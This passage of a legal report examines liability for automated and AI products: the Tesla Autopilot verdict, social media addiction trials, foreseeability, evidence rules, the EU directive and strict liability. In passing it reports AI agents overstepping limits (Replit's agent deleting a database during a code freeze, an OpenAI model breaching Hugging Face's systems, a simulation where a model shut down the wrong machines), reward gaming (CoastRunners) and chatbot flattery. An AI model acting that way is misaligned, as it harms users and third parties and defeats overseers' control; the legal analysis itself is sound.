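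Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

#### The arguments on appeal

The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the missing features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers did not expect them. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver assistance. Braking for hazards outside the lane might have made cars stop for things that were not there, causing other crashes. The Chamber adds that Tesla might have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance.

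The point about false alarms is serious, as Uber's experience in Tempe showed. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because a feature can be feasible before most companies adopt it. For example, General Motors had since 2017 sold Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways. It is also reasonable to ask more of a company that takes over part of the driving, since people pay less attention when a machine seems to be driving.

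The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida courts rarely allow them against a maker that met industry standards, and a state appeals court refused them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). State law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the maximum is $127.71 million. Bloom based it on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million.

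#### Was Tesla's objective at fault?

The plaintiffs came closest to blaming an objective in their claim about braking. Tesla had designed the car to obey a driver who pressed the accelerator, and had warned that Autopilot would not prevent this kind of crash. A car that followed that design perfectly would still have hit the SUV. The claims about location and driver monitoring concerned safeguards for situations that Autopilot or its driver could not handle.

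The verdict shows that a jury can find a car defective even though it worked as designed and the driver was mostly to blame. It does not show that Autopilot had the wrong objective, because the jury could have relied on the other missing features. The verdict also rests on the evidence in one case and does not bind other courts.

### The social media trials

The social media trials come closer to the question of objectives, because they concern products that companies tuned to hold people's attention. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube over the depression and anxiety of a young woman known as Kaley or KGM, who had used their platforms compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). It also awarded $3 million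 in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, as Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports.

The jurors voted ten to two for "yes" on every question about negligence and failure to warn (Good Morning America). LegalReader's *California Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Liable for Social Media Addiction* (2026) describes the finding as negligence in the "design or operation" of the platforms.

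Negligence depends on what a company did. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that a court considers whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken a precaution that the defendant did not. The jury could therefore find Meta and YouTube negligent without deciding that a feed is a defective product. It could also find that the companies failed to warn without deciding that they should have chosen another objective, because a maker may have to warn people about the risks of even a good design.

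The verdict shows that jurors will hold companies responsible for features that encourage heavy use, which are a large part of what an engagement objective produces. It is much weaker evidence of how often those features cause harm, because the jury only had to decide whether they had probably harmed this woman.

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and cannot be linked to one app, and Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Both companies have appealed, ABC News reported in July (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

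#### Settlements and state cases

KGM's trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the settlement of many similar cases. The next two cases did not reach a jury. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled a case due for trial in August, and the claimant dropped the remaining claims against Meta. All four companies then settled with two more claimants, K.D.B. and S.J., according to TechCentral.ie's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Snap settled last, on 2 November, two days before opening statements. A settlement contains no finding about a product, and companies may settle to limit their costs or to keep their executives from testifying.

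State governments have won far larger sums with different claims. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes an August trial in which states accused Meta of breaking consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's online privacy. The judge would have decided the case with an advisory jury, but Meta settled within days. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026) reported $17 billion and 47 states, while TechCentral.ie later reported more than $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. The states did not have to prove a design defect, so the size of the payment is not evidence of one.

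In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, and the combined penalty for harm to children later reached $942 million. A separate $25 billion order against Meta in the state was for deception about users' data. The child safety case was about protecting users from other people, so it does little to settle whether ranking posts by engagement is a defect.

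Hundreds of similar lawsuits against social media companies are still unresolved. If the coordinated cases against OpenAI reach a jury, the jury could examine an objective more directly, but the families would have to connect OpenAI's use of approval ratings in training to the version of ChatGPT each person used.

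## How do past incidents count in a product liability case?

A maker is normally liable for a poor design, a missing warning or negligence only if the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker should have anticipated that kind of harm. Earlier accidents are often a claimant's best evidence that it was foreseeable. But some scholars argue that the requirement doesn't work for machines that learn their own behaviour, because nobody can anticipate what they will do.

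### Can anyone foresee what a learning system will do?

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, Rachum-Twaig starts from the principle that people should think about the consequences of their actions, but only those they could reasonably foresee. Rachum-Twaig then argues that AI is unpredictable by design, because if engineers could predict every choice a robot would face and settle each one in advance, they would not need AI. Engineers can add fixed rules, such as never killing anyone, but a machine with enough rules to make everything predictable would no longer be learning.

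One objection is that a maker need only foresee the type of harm. Rachum-Twaig accepts this for self-driving cars, since the injuries from running a red light are foreseeable even if nobody can explain why the car ran it. The argument that AI harm is unforeseeable therefore depends on the premise that more advanced robots will be capable of almost any type of harm. If so, courts would have to either find such harm unforeseeable and leave victims without compensation, or call everything an AI does foreseeable and make companies pay for risks they could not avoid. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) likewise argues that newer systems unsettle two things tort law relies on, the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm.

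Lemley and Casey, whom Rachum-Twaig cites, describe a category of "unforeseen harms" that involve no defect or misuse. Many of these are specification failures, in which a robot acts sensibly given its goal, but the goal was poorly specified or the training data were flawed. Lemley and Casey also note that people want AI to be unpredictable, as long as the results are good. They acknowledge in a footnote that designers may miss a harm either because it was unforeseeable or because they lacked the resources to test for it. A harm is foreseeable if affordable testing would have revealed it, even if nobody predicted it.

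Rachum-Twaig's conclusion also follows partly from defining "AI" as only those programs whose actions are inherently unexplainable or unforeseeable. Rachum-Twaig concedes that this may not describe current robots. The article therefore shows that the law would have difficulty with such machines, but it doesn't show that any are on sale.

### The kind of harm

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews how US courts handle foreseeability in negligence cases. In most states, a jury can find that someone was careless even if the exact injury was not foreseeable. Two people who drive home equally drunk are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The jury must also decide whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury, and for this courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

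The answer can depend on how broadly a lawyer describes the harm. The Newtons' accident allows at least three descriptions:

| Description of the harm | Was it foreseeable in August 2016? |
|---|---|
| A robot vacuum damages something in a home | Yes, but this covers almost any accident |
| A robot vacuum spreads dog mess over floors and rugs | Yes, if earlier customers had reported it |
| A robot leaves 25-foot trails after a puppy fouls a rug one night in Little Rock | No, not in that detail |

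A claimant would prefer the broadest description of the harm, and a maker would prefer the narrowest. A record of similar accidents supports a description between the two, because it shows that the same kind of harm has happened before, in different houses and with different dogs.

Abungu also rejects the premise that unpredictability is inherent in AI. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over behaviour that people can interpret, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. The argument is persuasive where a more predictable design would have worked, as when the pneumonia researchers chose a simpler model that they could correct by hand. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot. Nobody has yet built an equally capable one whose behaviour is easy to predict, so the developer's choice is whether to sell the product at all.

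Claimants can still lose on foreseeability. Before a jury considers carelessness, a judge must decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability out of that decision, but most states include it, and many judges look closely at the particular injury. In the best-known case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have predicted harm to her. Somebody attacked by a chatbot's user could face the same objection.

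Abungu proposes that judges instead accept a general category of foreseeable harm, in which agents working with little or no human oversight injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help someone whose agent deleted a database.

### What iRobot knew

The argument about learning systems would not have helped iRobot, because the Roomba of 2016 followed hand-written rules. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither* distinguishes between "automated" AI, which carries out pre-programmed tasks, and "autonomous" AI, which learns and makes decisions independently. Shrestha argues that ordinary liability rules work for automated AI because people can trace the harm to human design.

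The spokesman's remark that iRobot saw such accidents "a lot" is good evidence that the company knew about this kind of harm. US evidence rules generally let a claimant use a company spokesman's statements against the company. But he spoke after the Newtons' accident and gave no dates, so the Newtons would have needed iRobot's complaint records to show when the company first knew.

The dates of past incidents matter because courts generally judge a design by what the maker knew, or should have known, when it sold the product. Complaints that reached iRobot before it sold the Newtons' robot would have supported claims about both the design and the manual. Later complaints could have supported a claim that iRobot should have warned existing owners, which many states require in some circumstances. Chantelle Darby's accident in November 2014 would have counted as direct notice only if somebody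 had told iRobot about it.

The spokesman also said that iRobot's engineers had not yet solved the problem. That statement would have helped the company a little, because it suggests no easy technical fix existed, but it would not have excused the missing warning.

### What an earlier accident can prove

The simplest use of an earlier accident is to show notice, meaning that the maker knew or should have known of the danger. A complaint can show notice without being accurate in every detail. US courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove the facts it reports. A newspaper article or incident database entry is therefore poor proof that an accident happened as described, but a claimant may still be able to use it to show that the maker had reason to investigate.

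Earlier accidents can also help prove that the product is dangerous. If hundreds of robots have caused the same kind of accident in different homes, the maker will find it hard to blame one careless owner. The number of accidents helps a court estimate the probability of harm, which it needs to apply Learned Hand's formula. Rachum-Twaig doubts that anyone can estimate the probability and size of the harm for an unpredictable machine, but a maker with records of past complaints can make a rough estimate.

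Suppose a million robots each run 300 times a year, and the company receives 500 complaints a year. If one affected owner in ten complains, there are about 5,000 accidents in 300 million runs, or one per 60,000 runs. If each accident costs the owner $1,000, the total is $5 million a year, or $5 per robot. A precaution that prevents most of these accidents for $1 per robot is worth taking, even if nobody can predict which robot will have the next one.

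A company's response to an earlier incident may show that a safer design was feasible. In April 2025, OpenAI quickly reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the model's standing instructions. Someone later harmed by a similar fault could use that change to show that at least a partial remedy was available and inexpensive.

Earlier accidents can also support punitive damages. Most states reserve these for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a known danger, so it matters who in the company knew about the danger and what they did about it. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to people outside the case when it judges how bad the company's conduct was, but may not punish the company for that harm.

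### What a jury may hear

A claimant who wants to use an earlier accident to prove that a product is dangerous must show that the two accidents were substantially similar. Courts compare the products, the conditions and the alleged causes. In the Newtons' case, an earlier accident in which a Roomba spread another dog's mess would pass this test, but one in which a Roomba fell downstairs would not.

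How similar two accidents are depends on the defect the claimant alleges. The 2016 crash near Williston, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, is similar to the 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides if the claimant alleges that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The two are less similar if the alleged defect is in detecting obstacles, because the system in the earlier crash did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky, whereas the later crash involved an SUV parked off the road. Courts usually apply a looser standard when the claimant uses the earlier accident only to show notice, since even a somewhat different accident can alert a maker to a danger.

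Chatbots make the comparison harder because the same model can answer the same question in different ways, and its maker may replace it between incidents. A claimant would probably do better to compare how the company trained the two versions than to look for matching sentences in two conversations.

#### Later repairs

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant may not use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. One reason is that companies might put off repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault. The claimant may use the repair for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the maker disputes it.

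The Newtons therefore could not have used the Roomba j7+ in federal court to prove that their older robot was defective. They could have used it to rebut a claim by iRobot that detecting dog mess was impossible. iRobot could have kept the j7+ out of the trial by conceding that detection was feasible and arguing about its cost instead.

Rule 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a repair to prove a defect only if the repair was made after the injury. Waymo finished installing its school bus update on 17 November 2025. If one of its cars had hit a child that October, the family could not have used the update to prove a defect. Rule 407 would not have excluded the update if the accident had happened in January 2026. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it, so a jury may be able to see a company's report on an accident even if it cannot hear about the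 repair.

States differ on whether plaintiffs can use safety changes made after an injury as evidence of a defect. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court held that the state's rule excluding such evidence does not apply to strict liability claims. Families suing OpenAI under strict liability in the coordinated San Francisco cases may therefore be able to use safeguards that the company added after a death.

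### Other companies' accidents and laboratory tests

Another company's accident can also give a maker notice. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and keep up with scientific discoveries. A company's ignorance of a danger well known in its field would therefore be a weak defence.

By this standard, xAI could hardly have claimed in 2025 that nobody could foresee users getting a chatbot to write hateful posts. Microsoft had famously withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users did this. The kind of harm was the same, even though the mechanisms differed. Replit's accident also put other makers of coding agents on notice.

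Well-known accidents also put users on notice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing British negligence law, notes that users often cannot foresee what an agent will decide, but expects user liability to become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge. A user who now gives an agent unrestricted access to a customer's only copy of a database would have less excuse than Jason Lemkin had.

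Laboratory demonstrations vary much more in their value as evidence. OpenAI's CoastRunners boat showed that a system can collect points without finishing the race. This gave engineers a reason to test their objectives, but it is hard to call it notice that a particular news feed or vacuum was dangerous. OpenAI's simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol shut down the wrong virtual machines is much closer to an actual accident because it involved the company's own product and a realistic task. OpenAI also published the result. If a customer later lost data in the same way, the company could not plausibly call the harm unforeseeable.

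### When nobody can say why the system acted

A claimant can have good records of an accident and still not know why the machine behaved as it did. Many scholars conclude that negligence and design claims will often fail because nobody can find the fault among millions of lines of software. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, replies that the claimant doesn't have to find the fault.

The article's title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. In the classic 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a man in the street. He did not have to prove what the staff had done wrong, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody was careless.

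Casey applies this reasoning to a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A Cruise car travelling at 12 miles an hour began to change lanes, then returned to its original lane when a minivan ahead slowed. On the way back, it hit Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson for passing when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently.

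To decide between these accounts, a jury would need to know where the car and the motorcycle were and what each did. A driverless car records much of this in detail, so the jury could judge its driving without reading its code. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists departure from an assigned task among the factors that matter when an AI agent causes harm, and logs could help show such a departure. Replit's logs, for example, could show whether the instruction to freeze the code was still in the conversation when the agent deleted the database.

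Casey's approach works best when people already know what careful behaviour looks like, as they do with driving. The inference also requires an accident that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, and nobody can say what ordinarily causes a new kind of accident. Earlier incidents also help show what the usual cause is. If investigators traced ten similar deletions to missing access controls, a jury has better reason to suspect the same cause in the eleventh.

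#### The malfunction doctrine

Product liability law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. Under the Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective without identifying the defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. Rachum-Twaig cites a suggestion that the doctrine could cover programming bugs in self-driving cars.

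Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend the doctrine to negligence claims against the developers of large general-purpose models. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan's examples include a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. The child's family could probably find evidence of negligence anyway, but having to do so raises their costs and weakens their position in settlement talks. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable care.

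The malfunction doctrine suits some specification failures better than others. An agent that deletes a database during a code freeze has clearly malfunctioned. Facebook's feed was working as the company had built it to when it promoted angry posts, so it did not malfunction. The Roomba falls in between, because it ran its program correctly but left a house filthy when its owners had bought it to clean. When a product was built to pursue the wrong objective, the claimant will usually still need to show what objective the maker should have chosen.

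### Evidence under the new European rules

The EU's 2024 directive deals with missing explanations more directly. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume some things in the claimant's favour unless the maker disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
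|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

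The last of these could help claimants considerably in cases about AI. According to the directive's preamble, they do not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. They must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and a record of similar incidents is one way to do so.

The directive also treats recalls differently from Rule 407. European courts deciding whether a product is defective take into account any recall or other safety intervention, although under the preamble these do not by themselves create a presumption of a defect. Courts may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. The EU's highest court accepted this in 2015 for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which patients depend on to stay alive. It is unclear how readily judges would apply the same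 reasoning to a vacuum, though identical copies of its software are at least as alike as two pacemakers.

#### Updates and the state of the art

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Under the directive, it cannot use this defence if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The maker would therefore be responsible for an update like the one that brought outdated instructions into Grok, even if the original product was sound. The directive does not itself require companies to issue updates, and courts will have to decide when a missing improvement makes a product unsafe.

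A maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence resembles Rachum-Twaig's argument, but its standard is strict. The EU's highest court held in 1997 that the most advanced knowledge counts, not just what is usual in the industry, as long as it was accessible when the maker put the product on the market. A well-publicised accident at another company, or a published laboratory result, could therefore defeat the defence. Under the new directive, the relevant period also includes the time the product remains within the maker's control, so a maker that updates its chatbot every month has to keep learning from new incidents.

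### Negligence or strict liability for AI agents?

Some scholars would hold AI companies liable for harm without proof of negligence or a defect. US law already imposes this kind of liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Institute for Law and AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care.

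The debate became more urgent after one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its system had breached several other services. The stolen data were fairly harmless, but Porcaro argues that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no company can fully remove.

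The best argument for strict liability is that a company should bear the risk that remains after it has taken every reasonable precaution, because it chose to run the system and profits from it. Under negligence, the victims bear that cost. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) makes this point about companies seeking vast revenues. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) adds that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. People who knowingly release something they cannot predict have a weak claim to avoid liability for it, although Rachum-Twaig treats the same uncertainty as a reason not to blame them.

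Ramakrishnan, by contrast, defends negligence mainly because it is general and flexible enough for models with so many uses. It can cover harm that does not involve the sale of a product, such as when a developer fails to protect a model from theft. Negligence also takes account of the models' benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose an AI service earns its maker $1 million a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, does $2 million of damage to strangers. If nobody else benefits, society loses $1 million a year. Negligence lets the service continue, while strict liability gives the company a reason to close it. But if other people gain $3 million a year that the company cannot charge for, society is $2 million better off with the service, and strict liability would still push the company to close it.

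*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes strict liability for every kind of AI harm, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools. However, Ramakrishnan acknowledges a serious gap in negligence law, which rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm and so might offer nothing to a customer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to such cases.

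For most of the products in this report, negligence and the ordinary defect tests seem adequate. The makers usually had an affordable precaution available, such as a warning, a day of testing or a limit on what an agent could delete. Even the Hugging Face breach looks partly like ordinary carelessness, since a company that takes nearly a week to notice an attack by its own system is probably not monitoring that system well enough. The case for strict liability is stronger where an agent harms strangers despite good precautions, because those strangers did not choose the product and cannot protect themselves.

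Either approach can discourage companies from looking for problems or keeping records of complaints, because those records can be used to prove notice and support punitive damages. The law reduces this incentive by holding makers to what they should have known, but it is hard to prove what an investigation would have found if nobody carried it out. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts should check how developers investigate risks before harm occurs. Rachum-Twaig proposes a duty to monitor robots after sale, along with emergency brakes and continuing software support. A maker that met these duties would be liable only if the victim proved negligence, while one that did not would be presumed negligent, so ignoring complaints would no longer be safer for the company.
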